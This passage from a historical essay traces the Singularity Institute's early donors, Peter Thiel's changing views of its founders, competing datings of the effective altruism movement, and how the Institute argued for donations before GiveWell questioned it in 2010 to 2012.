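Thiel's comments on AI around that time were compatible with the Institute's concerns. After a lecture based on *Zero to One*, his 2014 book about start-ups, someone asked him whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk was. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes his answer. Thiel said that he was "super pro-technology", but he also compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing on Earth. He said the first thing anybody would ask about the aliens is whether they are friendly, a question the Institute had been asking about AI since 2000.

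Thiel gave his explanation much later, in a talk to the Oxford Union. A blogger transcribed the passage under the title *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Thiel recalled that in about 2003 people still told a mostly hopeful story about AI, and that the Institute had wanted faster progress with a little care. By 2015, when he was back in touch with people from that world, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He said the group had "devolved" into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp" and had moved from transhumanism to something "Luddite". He said his suspicion was finally confirmed by an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy because, he argued, humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests.

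Thiel was describing events from eight to twenty years earlier, and part of his account fits the evidence badly. The Institute he funded was more cautious than the one he remembered, which resembles the Institute the Atkinses funded in 2000. By the time Thiel first gave, it had already put proof of safety ahead of building anything. Its 2007 appeal, for the challenge that Thiel backed, referred to "the opportunity and the risk".

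Thiel's memory still has some basis. In 2007 the Institute's main stated purpose was still to build AI, and in 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog. Its annual Summit was full of people excited about new technology. A donor who came to the parties and read the announcements could reasonably have thought the Institute wanted AI soon. Thiel may also have paid most attention to the part of its message he agreed with.

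The talk does not fully explain why Thiel's gifts ended. They had stopped by 2015, so the 2022 post cannot have been the cause, and in the transcribed passage Thiel describes losing sympathy with the group without saying that he stopped giving for that reason. The link to his funding comes from the blogger, who called the framing "speculative and somewhat polemical". Thiel may instead have stopped because MIRI had sold the Summit, the activity closest to his own interests, and turned to mathematical research, because it had begun to find other donors, or because he had AI companies to invest in. Still, lost sympathy is a plausible reason, because it fits what he had told Bailey in 2007. He supported people who would steer a fast technology, and he would have had little reason to keep giving once he believed that they wanted to slow it down.

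### What he has said since

Thiel's later criticism does not rest on a belief that AI is safe. At a 2021 conference, COSM reported, he doubted that a general AI would be friendly, meaning one that "won't kill us". He said that human minds might be a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that friendliness is a human value that would be hard to program. He added that a superior mind might turn people into dinosaurs instead of curing cancer. Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument since the early 2000s.

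They disagree about what to do. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, partly transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, Thiel granted that an AI company's promises might well be propaganda and that the technology might go badly wrong. But he thought the remedy he heard most often, worldwide control over computing power, sounded "even worse". He repeated the point in 2025 to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. In the passage that the journalist Matthew d'Ancona quotes, Thiel said that people's usual answer to existential risks was "one-world governance", and that a totalitarian world state should be counted among the dangers.

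Thiel had said almost exactly this about Bill Joy in 2007. His opinion of world government, at least, has hardly changed, while the people he once funded have moved closer to a position he had already rejected. His claim that the group changed around him is more accurate on this point than on how eager the Institute had been to build AI. He is less reliable about other people's views. *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, notes by a listener who found the talk very interesting, says he "grossly misquoted" a paper by Nick Bostrom on dangerous technologies.

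Thiel's language became much harsher in September 2025, when he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. According to recordings that reached the press, he said in the first lecture that the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist, but that in the twenty-first century it would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer". SpaceDaily identified the two as the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo thought it was the first time Thiel had described Yudkowsky this way. Thiel was offering Yudkowsky as an example of a type, but it was still a remarkable thing to say about a man whose work he had helped fund for roughly ten years.

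He was still developing the idea in 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he called people who want to halt or tightly control technology in the name of safety "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In July, Fortune (2026) described an essay in which his Antichrist wins people over by promising peace and offering to manage civilisation's dangers. AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky and climate activists were again given as examples of the legionnaires.

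Thiel now also groups the rationalists with the effective altruists. He told Rogan that he did not like "the Effective Altruist people" or the Luddites but thought they were winning the arguments, and he spoke of "the Effective Altruists, the anti-AI people" as if they were the same. He knows something of both movements, having funded the Institute for years and spoken at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. But he was describing opponents who agree about regulating AI in the 2020s, and that agreement does not show that they started from the same ideas.

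## What counts as before effective altruism

The Institute opened in July 2000, but it is much harder to say when effective altruism began. It could date from the first use of the phrase, from the first organisations that now belong to it, from when their supporters became a movement, or from when that movement settled on a name. The possible dates run from January 2003 to February 2013, and most of the gifts described so far fall between them.

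### The phrase

The earliest known use of the phrase "effective altruism" is in "EffectiveAltruism", a page that a contributor called Anand wrote in January 2003 on the wiki of SL4, the mailing list from which the rationalist community grew. The page recommended work towards the Singularity as the most effective kind of altruism. Few people seem to have remembered it. Readers of *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014), an essay by one of the movement's Oxford founders, learned of the page from a comment in August 2017, more than three years after the essay appeared.

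Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" once, in May 2007, in the Overcoming Bias post *Scope Insensitivity* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The post describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the number of birds made almost no difference. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to be an effective altruist has to think with the part of the brain that handles the zeros, not just the part that pities one oil-soaked bird.

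"Effective" is an ordinary adjective here, as in "an effective teacher". Yudkowsky was describing how a person should think, and did not suggest that such people formed a group or needed a name. But his advice is very close to what effective altruists later taught, so the post is better evidence of shared ideas than of the name's origin.

In December 2014 a commenter told MacAskill that his history of the term "effective altruism" was unfair to MIRI, because Yudkowsky had used the term four years before anyone in Oxford. The commenter added that many of the Oxford group, including the philosopher Toby Ord, had read LessWrong, so even saying they had reinvented the phrase independently was a stretch. Yudkowsky replied in May 2015 that he had been surprised to find the phrase in his own post, and that he would be more surprised if Ord had remembered it than if Ord had not. He wrote that there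 are only so many things to call the idea, and that saying he coined the term "might be giving me too much credit".

His reply deserves some weight because he had more to gain than anyone from the opposite answer. Somebody in Oxford could still have picked up the two words and forgotten where. But the Oxford group reached the name by combining words from lists, which explains it without assuming that anyone borrowed it.

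### The first organisations

GiveWell is the oldest of the organisations that people usually place at the start of effective altruism. GiveWell's *Our Story* traces it to eight friends in finance who researched charities in their spare time and found it too much work for a part-time project. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began working on GiveWell full-time. They wanted to know where to donate, and nothing in that account suggests that they meant to start a movement.

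Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a significant share of their income to cost-effective charities, came closer to one. Ord and Will MacAskill launched it in Oxford in November 2009. By its own account, it had 23 members at the launch (Giving What We Can, 2019) and 64 within a year, with pledges worth $21 million. At first it focused only on global poverty, so a donor who cared mainly about AI had little reason to join.

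Sources give different starting dates for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good. MacAskill gives February 2011 for a quiet first launch. A page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives July, and the *Timeline of effective altruism*, another history compiled by Issa Rice, gives October. Others give November. Most of the disagreement is probably because the project was first called High Impact Careers. A LessWrong post, *new website on careers for optimal philanthropy* (2011), announced the site on November 22, and the site's team added that 80,000 Hours was the same project with a new name. July is the least convincing of the four dates, because the same EA Forum page says the old name lasted about a year, which would put the name change well into 2012.

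The team also asked LessWrong's readers for criticism, because the two groups seemed to have "a significant overlap of interests". People don't usually write this way to members of their own group, so at least some of the Oxford organisers seem to have thought of LessWrong in late 2011 as a separate community with similar concerns.

### The vote of December 2011

By the summer of 2011, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to form a single charity so that they could pay staff, and they needed a name for it. They also had no good word for the people they hoped to attract. According to MacAskill, they usually used the joke term "super-hardcore do-gooder", and in October he complained to his colleagues that it was holding them back.

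To find a better name, one organiser sorted the suggestions into three lists: words for a kind of person (altruist, utilitarian, humanist), words for how that person acts (rational, optimal, effective) and words for a kind of body (network, institute, centre). Voters could combine a word from each. This produced a shortlist of fifteen names, including the Rational Altruist Community, the Evidence-based Charity Association, the Optimal Altruism Network and the Big Visions Network. "Rational" appeared in four of the names and "effective" in two.

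The group voted on December 5, 2011, and the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. MacAskill had been pushing for "effective altruism". Michelle Hutchinson, whom the organisers planned to hire as one of their first employees, preferred "rational altruism", and people from Leverage Research, a new organisation interested in movement-building, preferred "strategic altruism". MacAskill remembers that nobody felt strongly about it. GiveWell kept using "rational altruism" for a while. If that name had won, the movement would share a word with the rationalist community, and the two would probably look more closely related even if the rest of their history were the same.

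MacAskill lists seventeen voters and is not certain the list is complete. It includes none of the Institute's staff or donors mentioned so far, so the Institute probably had no direct part in choosing the name. But the voters expected the Centre to be a legal entity that the public would never notice, and did not think they were naming a movement. MacAskill thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on.

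The name "effective altruism" took more than a year to become standard. On March 12, 2012, Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who has blogged about the movement since its early days, asked his readers what to call it. His post *A Name for a Movement?* (Kaufman, 2012) lists eight names then in use, including Smart Giving, Efficient Charity, Optimal Philanthropy and Effective Altruism, and he was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". That June, the organisers of a new student network were still calling it the "Strategic/Effective Altruism Network" on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. In February 2013, Kaufman added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

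The Singularity Institute had become MIRI a month earlier. If effective altruism began when its name was settled, every gift the Institute received under its old name came before the movement, including gifts from people who were already reading about efficient charity on LessWrong.

### Kaufman's dating of the movement

*When Did EA Start?* (Kaufman, 2023) concludes that the effective altruism movement did not exist at the beginning of 2008, existed by 2012, and did not start at any single moment in between. Kaufman was looking for when the ideas began to attract people, which he thought was later than when someone first wrote them down.

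He therefore gives little weight to early texts such as the 2003 wiki page, Bostrom's 2003 paper on how much value humanity loses by delaying technological progress, GiveWell's first blog post (December 2006) and Yudkowsky's 2007 post. These help to date the ideas, but most came before there was a group of people who held them.

Kaufman sees the first sign of such a group on Felicifia, where discussion during 2009 started to feel like an early effective altruist community. Giving What We Can followed in November, but he does not fully count it because of its focus on poverty. Next, in December 2010, Roko Mijic ran a contest on LessWrong for the best explanation of what people now call effective altruism, and the blogger Scott Alexander won with an essay called *Efficient Charity*. Kaufman thinks this looks very much like a movement, because several people were working together to put shared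 ideas into a form that would spread. He is fairly sure that the movement existed by the launch of 80,000 Hours in November 2011, and certain that it existed by March 2012, when his own post called it "a young movement".

This is one participant's judgement, and someone who gave more weight to pledges or to GiveWell's readers could reasonably choose an earlier year. The contest is still striking evidence, because one of the movement's first collective efforts took place on the site where the Institute recruited. Alexander published the winning essay on December 24, 2010, three days after the Institute opened the Tallinn-Evans challenge. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) began by asking whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy", one of the eight names Kaufman listed fifteen months later.

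Kaufman also does not start from the founding dates of organisations because, he argues, the oldest ones became effective altruist over time. His main example is the Institute, which he says was not something an effective altruist would have recognised at first and had no community around it. The claim about community is a little too strong, because SL4 already existed, but Kaufman is right that the much larger community around LessWrong came later.

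### Four gifts under each dating

The table compares these dates with those of four gifts: the Atkinses' first support for Yudkowsky, Thiel's first matching challenge, the Tallinn-Evans challenge, and the summer challenge, which MIRI opened on July 22 with *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). "Before" means the gift came before the event in the first column.

| Start of effective altruism | Atkinses, 2000 | Thiel, 2006 | Tallinn-Evans, 2010 | Summer 2011 |
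|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 wiki page, January 2003 | Before | After | After | After |
| Yudkowsky's phrase, May 2007 | Before | Before | After | After |
| GiveWell full-time, 2007 | Before | Before | After | After |
| Giving What We Can, November 2009 | Before | Before | After | After |
| Kaufman's movement, 2008 to 2012 | Before | Before | During | During |
| 80,000 Hours, February to November 2011 | Before | Before | Before | Depends on the launch date |
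| Vote on the name, December 2011 | Before | Before | Before | Before |

Only the Atkinses' gift came before effective altruism in every row. Thiel's did in all but one, and that row relies on a forgotten wiki page, which is too weak a basis for deciding the matter, so for practical purposes he gave before effective altruism too. The case is much weaker for the challenges of 2010 and 2011. Both clearly came before effective altruism only if it started with the vote, which is a poor choice of starting point because the voters were looking for a name for something that already existed and was growing.

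The table dates individual gifts, but donors are harder to classify because Evans and Thiel each gave both before and after effective altruism began. Evans gave in 2004, before GiveWell existed, and was still backing donation matches in 2011. Thiel remained a funder until about 2015.

None of the rows dates effective altruism from its underlying ideas, and doing so could reverse the result. The *Timeline of effective altruism* begins in 1971, when the philosopher Peter Singer wrote an essay arguing that people in rich countries should give far more than they usually do to relieve suffering. Ord later drew on Singer's arguments when he started Giving What We Can. If effective altruism is as old as that essay, even the Atkinses' funding came almost thirty years after it began.

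### One of four communities

Jacy Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, describes the movement as the convergence, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four communities that already overlapped. He lists them in order of founding:

- the Singularity Institute and LessWrong;
- GiveWell, and Good Ventures, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give;
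- Felicifia, which became a public forum in 2008;
- Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

Anthis dates LessWrong to 2006, the year Overcoming Bias began, but LessWrong itself opened only nine months before Giving What We Can. The Institute is still the oldest organisation on the list by several years, although the site where most of its later supporters gathered is about as old as the Oxford groups.

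The communities shared members from early on. Anthis names Ord, MacAskill and Carl Shulman, who also wrote papers for the Institute, among the people who were active on Felicifia and stayed with effective altruism. In *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* (June 2012), one of the student network's organisers assured Felicifia's readers that LessWrong and people worried about existential risk had not dominated the network. That assurance would have been unnecessary unless LessWrong readers were already a noticeable part of the movement.

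Anthis came to effective altruism through Felicifia as a teenager, and he argues that dozens of people deserve credit for building it, so a broad list of founding communities helps his argument. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* says that the movement took shape between 2009 and 2012 and instead lists GiveWell and the rationality community among its precursors. A precursor is less closely tied to a movement than a founding community is, because it can remain outside the movement. But the same page says that the rationalists and the effective altruists have always overlapped heavily, and it repeats Anthis's list of Felicifia users, so it is not fully independent of his account.

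If Anthis is even roughly right, the Institute's being older than effective altruism shows much less than it first seems to. A founding part of something can be older than the whole, as Massachusetts is older than the United States. GiveWell is a closer example. It had been working full-time for more than four years before the vote in Oxford, and it was about six years old when GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) said it was proud to belong to the "nascent" movement. An argument that puts the Institute outside effective altruism only because it came first would absurdly put GiveWell outside too.

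The comparison is limited because GiveWell said that it belonged to the movement and already had a similar purpose in 2007, while the Institute's purpose in 2000 was to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. An organisation can also start outside a movement and join it later, and Kaufman describes the Institute this way. If he is right, its first donors were paying for something that was not yet effective altruist in any useful sense. The Institute had changed a good deal by the time Thiel, Tallinn and the LessWrong readers supported it. Whether it had already become part of what Anthis describes depends on the reasons it gave people for donating, which can't be determined from the dates.

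## Whether the donors were already asked to do the most good

Even if the Singularity Institute came before effective altruism, it could have raised its money with the arguments that effective altruists later used. The best evidence is its appeals to donors, in which it explained why anyone should fund its work. Some of the most explicit appeals date from 2002, five years before GiveWell's founders left their jobs in finance.

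### The web pages of 2002

On a web page called "Six Reasons Why Small Donations Matter", online by December 2002, the Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It answered that the Singularity was "the most effective means we know" for turning a given sum of money into as much real good as possible for as many people as possible. Gleiberman, a hostile source who thinks effective altruism is a Trojan horse for transhumanism, nevertheless quotes the Institute's own words from an archived copy in *Effective Altruism: Doing Transhumanism Better* (2023).

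A second page, "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", contained the reasoning. Gleiberman quotes the Institute's claim there that a smarter-than-human AI would be a means of "directly solving such contemporary problems as cancer, AIDS, world hunger, poverty". The Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, quoted more of the page in *Singularity Summit 09* (2009). The Institute wrote there that nobody could set an upper limit on what a superintelligence might do, just as Benjamin Franklin could not have predicted electronic circuits from his experiments with electricity, but it thought people could set a lower limit. It reasoned that if people can see how more or faster human thinking would solve a problem, a mind smarter than any human should be able to solve it too.

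Put together, the two pages make roughly this argument:

1. People solve problems by using intelligence, and theirs is limited.
2. A superintelligence could solve at least the problems that people could solve with more or faster thought, including disease and poverty.
3. An ordinary charity works on one of these problems, while a superintelligence would work on all of them.
4. A donation to the Institute helps to bring a superintelligence about.
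5. So a dollar does more good there than at any other charity.

The fourth step is the weak one. A donor deciding where to send $100 needs to know how much sooner or more likely the money would make a superintelligence, and the quoted passages give no figure. The mailing-list writer who compared the Extropy Institute with the Red Cross in October 2000 at least guessed at one, supposing that the Extropy Institute would bring the Singularity four days closer. Without such a figure, the argument works only if a superintelligence is so valuable that any effect on its timing or probability, however small, outweighs everything else.

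Anyone who promises a large enough benefit can argue this way. Aubrey de Grey, a co-founder of the Methuselah prize for anti-ageing research, did so in 2006. Gleiberman quotes him as writing that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young, so helping to cure ageing would save more lives than any other work. To judge whether feeding the starving was more urgent, de Grey compared the years of healthy life that each policy would add. The Institute and the Methuselah Foundation shared major donors, so some of them could have heard each group claim that donations to it would do the most good. At most one group could be right, and neither gave donors a way to tell which.

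### The wiki page of January 2003

The "EffectiveAltruism" page on the SL4 wiki was not an Institute appeal, but its author, Anand, made the same comparison and considered the donor's side of it more carefully. Anand began by observing that some ways of improving humanity's condition are more effective than others, whether a person has $100 or $100 million to spend. Anand then ranked three ways a donor could spend $1,000. Buying jewellery or other possessions for a loved one came last. Giving the money to a foundation that fights AIDS in Africa was much better, and Anand called this "wonderful and commendable". Anand ranked supporting work towards the Singularity first because it would do greater and longer-lasting good.

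Anand conceded that this might be less emotionally satisfying than helping people with AIDS, but argued that the donor should do it anyway. Effective altruists would later give donors much the same advice, telling them to choose by results even when another cause moves them more. However, Anand did not estimate those results and relied on "everything that I know about trying to do what's good". Most early effective altruists focused on global health and would have reversed his ranking.

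### From hastening the Singularity to avoiding a disaster

The Institute was still citing medical benefits in May 2004, when Emerson wrote in its bulletin that a safe singularity would make it much easier to prevent and treat Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. Emerson also wrote that the Institute offered "the rare opportunity for rational philanthropy", and the bulletin linked to the page on small donations.

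A short question-and-answer section in the same bulletin explained why the Institute worked on AI and not on, say, connecting brains to computers. AI seemed closer, and easier for a small organisation to speed up. Starting a serious project would take fewer resources, and partial successes would be more useful. The answer compared what limited money could achieve in different fields, but only among routes to the Singularity. It also gave the Institute two separate aims, which were to "accelerate the singularity" by accelerating AI and to protect the singularity's integrity by making the AI Friendly.

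These aims can conflict, since checking that an AI is safe takes time. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a paper, "Astronomical Waste", on which aim should take priority. Gleiberman quotes the main steps of its argument. Bostrom began with what would be lost through delay. So many people could live in the galaxies around ours that settling them even one second earlier would add more than 10^29 lives (a one followed by 29 zeros). He remarked that few other philanthropic causes could match this. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of wellbeing, would therefore seem to have a duty to speed up technology.

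Bostrom thought this was the wrong lesson, because humanity might never settle the galaxies. An event he called an existential risk might first wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Humanity would then lose nearly all of its future, rather than the small part it would lose through delay.

A small reduction in the chance of disaster can outweigh a very long delay. Suppose that the future would last T years and be worth V in total, with its value spread evenly. A delay of d years then loses V × d/T, while lowering the chance of disaster by p gains V × p. The two are equal when d = T × p. If T is a billion years and p is one percentage point, d is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept any shorter delay in exchange for that reduction in risk. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority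 number one, two, three and four".

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting people who do not exist yet, and who never will if things go wrong. Someone who cares only about people alive today has a stronger reason to hurry, because many of them will die waiting. Bostrom has since examined that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which points out that going without superintelligence is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day. The Institute's appeal to cancer and AIDS patients in 2002 and its later appeal to the survival of humanity could therefore both follow from the rule of doing the most good, with different answers about whose good counts.

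It is hard to know how much Bostrom's paper influenced the Institute, because Yudkowsky was already moving towards caution and he and Bostrom belonged to the same small circle. In August 2004 the Institute sponsored the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, where Bostrom, who chaired the association, was due to speak. By then the Institute was using his term "existential risk" in its policy on when to start building an AI.

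By December 2010 the Institute's appeal no longer mentioned the cures. In the text that Sotala reposted as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Michael Anissimov defined "optimal philanthropy" as "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent". "Expected" means that a donor multiplies each possible benefit by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous benefit can count for more than a small but certain one. "Future" includes the people Bostrom was counting. Anissimov wrote that greater-than-human intelligence could transform the world "for better or for worse", and asked donors to help encourage a favourable outcome.

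Anissimov did not use the word "risk", but his colleagues did elsewhere. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly make themselves smarter. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* listed "well-researched documents making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy" among the Institute's plans for 2011.

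The change was gradual, with the older message staying in use for years. "Why Work Toward the Singularity?" was still on the suggested reading list for the October 2009 Summit. One reader of the December 2010 appeal mentioned that the Institute had a page on the value of small donations, probably based on the one from 2002. A supporter who gave in 2009 or 2010 could have had either argument in mind, or both.

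### The efficient charity contest

Many readers of the 2010 appeal on LessWrong had just spent several weeks discussing how to choose a charity. Roko Mijic had a friend who was thinking of leaving management consultancy, a potentially lucrative career, for eco-tourism to make the world a better place. The two had argued about it, and Mijic could find no good article to send. He asked LessWrong users to write one by December 1 that would introduce efficient charity to an intelligent newcomer without jargon. John Salvatier offered a $100 prize.

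On December 12, Roko (2010) named Jonah Sinick and Scott Alexander joint winners in *$100 for the best article on efficient charty*. Alexander had posted from a throwaway account so that his name would not sway the judging. *When Did EA Start?* credits only Alexander, perhaps because his essay became much better known. Roko asked both winners to keep the money and not offer to donate it.

Alexander compared choosing a charity to packing for the Arctic. If studies had shown that only travellers with good boots, a good coat and good food survived, he wrote, anyone who wanted to live should buy those things, whatever gear they preferred. He argued that one charity must likewise be better than all the others, the one that gives the most help to the most people per dollar. He admitted that this was vague, and that readers would have to decide for themselves whether $100 was better spent on raising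 forty children's marks by a grade, preventing one death from tuberculosis or saving twenty acres of rainforest.

His rule is the same as the Institute's 2002 rule, but he argued for it differently. In the imaginary Arctic study, thousands of people are sent out with different combinations of gear, and travellers know what to pack because someone counted who survived. The Institute could not offer its donors evidence like this, because nobody had yet created a superintelligence and the Institute expected humanity to get only one attempt.

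### Comparison, evidence and membership

Effective altruists compare charities by how much good each dollar does. The Institute was doing this by 2002, so it cannot have learned the idea from effective altruism. This only partly supports independence in ideas, because both could have drawn on a common source. The Institute's formula of the most good for the greatest number of people closely echoes the utilitarians, as does Bostrom's argument. Peter Singer, whose arguments Ord drew on, is also a utilitarian. The Institute and effective altruism probably both took the comparison from utilitarianism, and the Institute applied it to AI before anyone applied it to malaria nets under the name of effective altruism.

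The appeals did not show what the Institute had achieved with earlier donations, which was the evidence GiveWell asked for. A project meant to succeed once, at some unknown date, has no such results. The Institute's supporters had estimates instead. Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, roughly calculated in a talk that every $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives." Readers on LessWrong later disagreed about whether she meant funding for the Institute or for work on existential risk in general. One of them calculated that $150 would save as many people as Oskar Schindler had, and regretted that warm feelings did not scale up as well.

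Eight lives per dollar means $1 million lowers the chance of human extinction by about 0.11 percentage points, if the estimate counts only the roughly seven billion people then alive. Nobody could have checked this, and a careful person might have put the number a thousand times lower, or thought the work would make things worse. In the comments on the 2011 summer appeal, one reader wrote that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that was probably wrong. Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded the effective altruist research group Rethink Priorities, called the figure "an awful, awful lot" and said that if it was true, he would give his money to the Institute. Both accepted lives per dollar as the right measure and were arguing about the number.

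The early appeals also did not ask anyone to join a movement for effective giving. The movement they mentioned was for the Singularity. In his appeal of November 2002, Yudkowsky counted "building a Singularity movement" among the first steps that his fellowship had already advanced, and in 2004 Emerson asked readers to spread the word because "the movement for a safe singularity" grew by word of mouth. Kaufman judged that the early Institute was not recognisably effective altruist. He is right if he means its evidence or its membership, but his judgement is harder to defend for the page on small donations. If the word "Singularity" were removed, a reader today would probably guess that an effective altruist had written that page.

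By 2010 outsiders had noticed the likeness. A GiveWell staff member wrote that June that the community around the Institute was interesting partly because so many of its members thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, defended it against GiveWell's criticism in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, which still called it "an important target of optimal philanthropy". Both sides used the same standard but disagreed about whether the Institute met it.

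### What the donors themselves said

All of this concerns what the Institute argued, but people do not always give for the reasons in an appeal. In "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", the Institute acknowledged that it could not "presume to speak for the volunteers and donors". It guessed that many supporters shared a sense of being present at a critical moment in history, with a chance to win a victory for humanity. That feeling can lead someone to give without comparing charities.

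Some gifts also came too early for the appeals to explain them. The Atkinses, for example, had been paying Yudkowsky since 2000. When their money ran out in 2002, Brian Atkins called the Institute "well worth helping" but did not claim that it was the best place to give. Yudkowsky, looking for a new sponsor that month, called it "ultraleveraged", meaning that a little money could have a very large effect, but he did not compare it with other charities. The Institute may have thought that small donors wanted such a comparison, while large ones wanted a bold project.

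Thiel thought in terms of leverage as well. In its summer 2011 appeal, the Institute quoted him as saying that his key question was always "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" This is closer to effective altruism than anything he told Bailey in 2007, because it is about what extra money would achieve. But he described it as an investor's question, and the Institute had good reason to choose the quotation that would sound best to its readers.

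The small donors of December 2010 left much better evidence. One signed off with "Here's to optimal philanthropy!" Another reported giving "1,000 units of caring". A commenter under the same post pointed out that many readers believed a donor should find the most effective charity and give it everything, though the commenter was not convinced. On that view, a donor should give the Institute either everything or nothing. Someone replied that a gift to the second-best charity still does some good. If the best charity does twice as much good per pound, £100 given to the second-best does half the good it could have done.

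The donor who had emptied a bank account set off a longer argument about whether others should do the same. One reader imagined a man called John with a 3 per cent chance of losing his job, and measured outcomes in "utils", or units of wellbeing. If the gift was worth 27 utils and hardship would take away 300, giving had an expected value of 0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300, or 17.19 utils, against 0.97 for keeping the money. Others reasonably objected that the result depended on invented numbers. Another reader argued that anyone who thought it right to give the Institute $10,000 must already believe that this did more good than saving a child's life in a poor country, and asked whether eviction was really 33 times worse than letting a child die.

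These people were clearly comparing causes by the good they did, though some also enjoyed the approval. Readers gave each other "karma", the site's points for popular comments, for announcing donations, and soon worked out a rate of about $32 per point. One donor gave $100, joking that they abhorred the Institute but wanted to turn money into karma. People who announce their gifts on LessWrong are the most likely to use its vocabulary, so the thread may well overstate how common it was among all donors to compare causes this way.

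Not every reader who reasoned this way chose the Institute. In *Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)?*, a LessWrong reader wanted to support the Institute but doubted that it was the best value "in a dollars-per-life sense", and asked for the best alternative. The title implies that the Institute was a serious candidate for the best charity.

Two supporters link the Institute's funding to efficient charity more directly. Salvatier paid for the contest prize in 2010 and helped back the Institute's matching challenge the following summer. Brian Tomasik, then writing as Alan Dawrst, gave to the Institute and published his own recommendations on where to donate. A LessWrong reader shared these as a guide to how cost-effective it was to give to the Institute. Kaufman lists Tomasik's 2006 post on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more, among the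 early writings of effective altruism. These two, at least, probably gave for the reason the appeal offered. Zahra and Cartmell, who gave $198,000 between them in 2007, seem to have left no public explanation.

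## How GiveWell judged the Institute, 2010 to 2012

Several donors asked GiveWell whether the Institute was a better choice than GiveWell's charities. Holden Karnofsky, who evidently wrote the June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, answered that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He thought the values of the community around the Institute overlapped strongly with GiveWell's, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and encouraged interested readers to do the same.

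### Pascal's mugging

One reader, Paul Crowley, asked under the post how even the best charity for people alive today could compete with one that slightly reduced the risk of extinction. Karnofsky agreed with the point if taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential-risk charities. He had heard many proposals and was not convinced that any would noticeably improve humanity's chances. He was also bothered that the arguments would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. He feared that giving on that basis would be falling for a "Pascal's mugging".

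The term comes from a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You are almost sure the stranger is lying. But the expected harm grows with the number of deaths threatened, and the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh five dollars. Someone who decides by expected harm alone will therefore pay anyone who makes a large enough threat. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

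Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities if he trusted the figures. He would pay, for example, to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one death on average. But he had no figure he trusted for the Institute. He could not comfortably say its chance of success was above any particular threshold, and suspected that if he did, it would only be because the human brain cannot give a vague story a low enough probability.

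Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, replied with the example of voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and it would be odd to call voting there a mugging. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 70 million of the roughly seven billion people then alive, so a donor with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that would save an average of seven. Beckstead admitted that many people vote while few work on preventing extinction. He also admitted that he could not prove a donor's chance was that high, though he found it plausible for a lifetime of effective donations. The two mainly disagreed about whether anyone could defend a specific minimum probability.

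### The conversation of February 2011

Karnofsky had a chance to test these doubts in February 2011, when he interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellows programme, and some colleagues. He posted his notes to GiveWell's mailing list on April 30, according to Timelines.

Much of the work the staff described was only indirectly connected to AI. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to interpret the research on confusing subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that making sense of the world is a skill. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the Institute's ideas in academic journals. Other staff worked on theory, including how an AI could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal.

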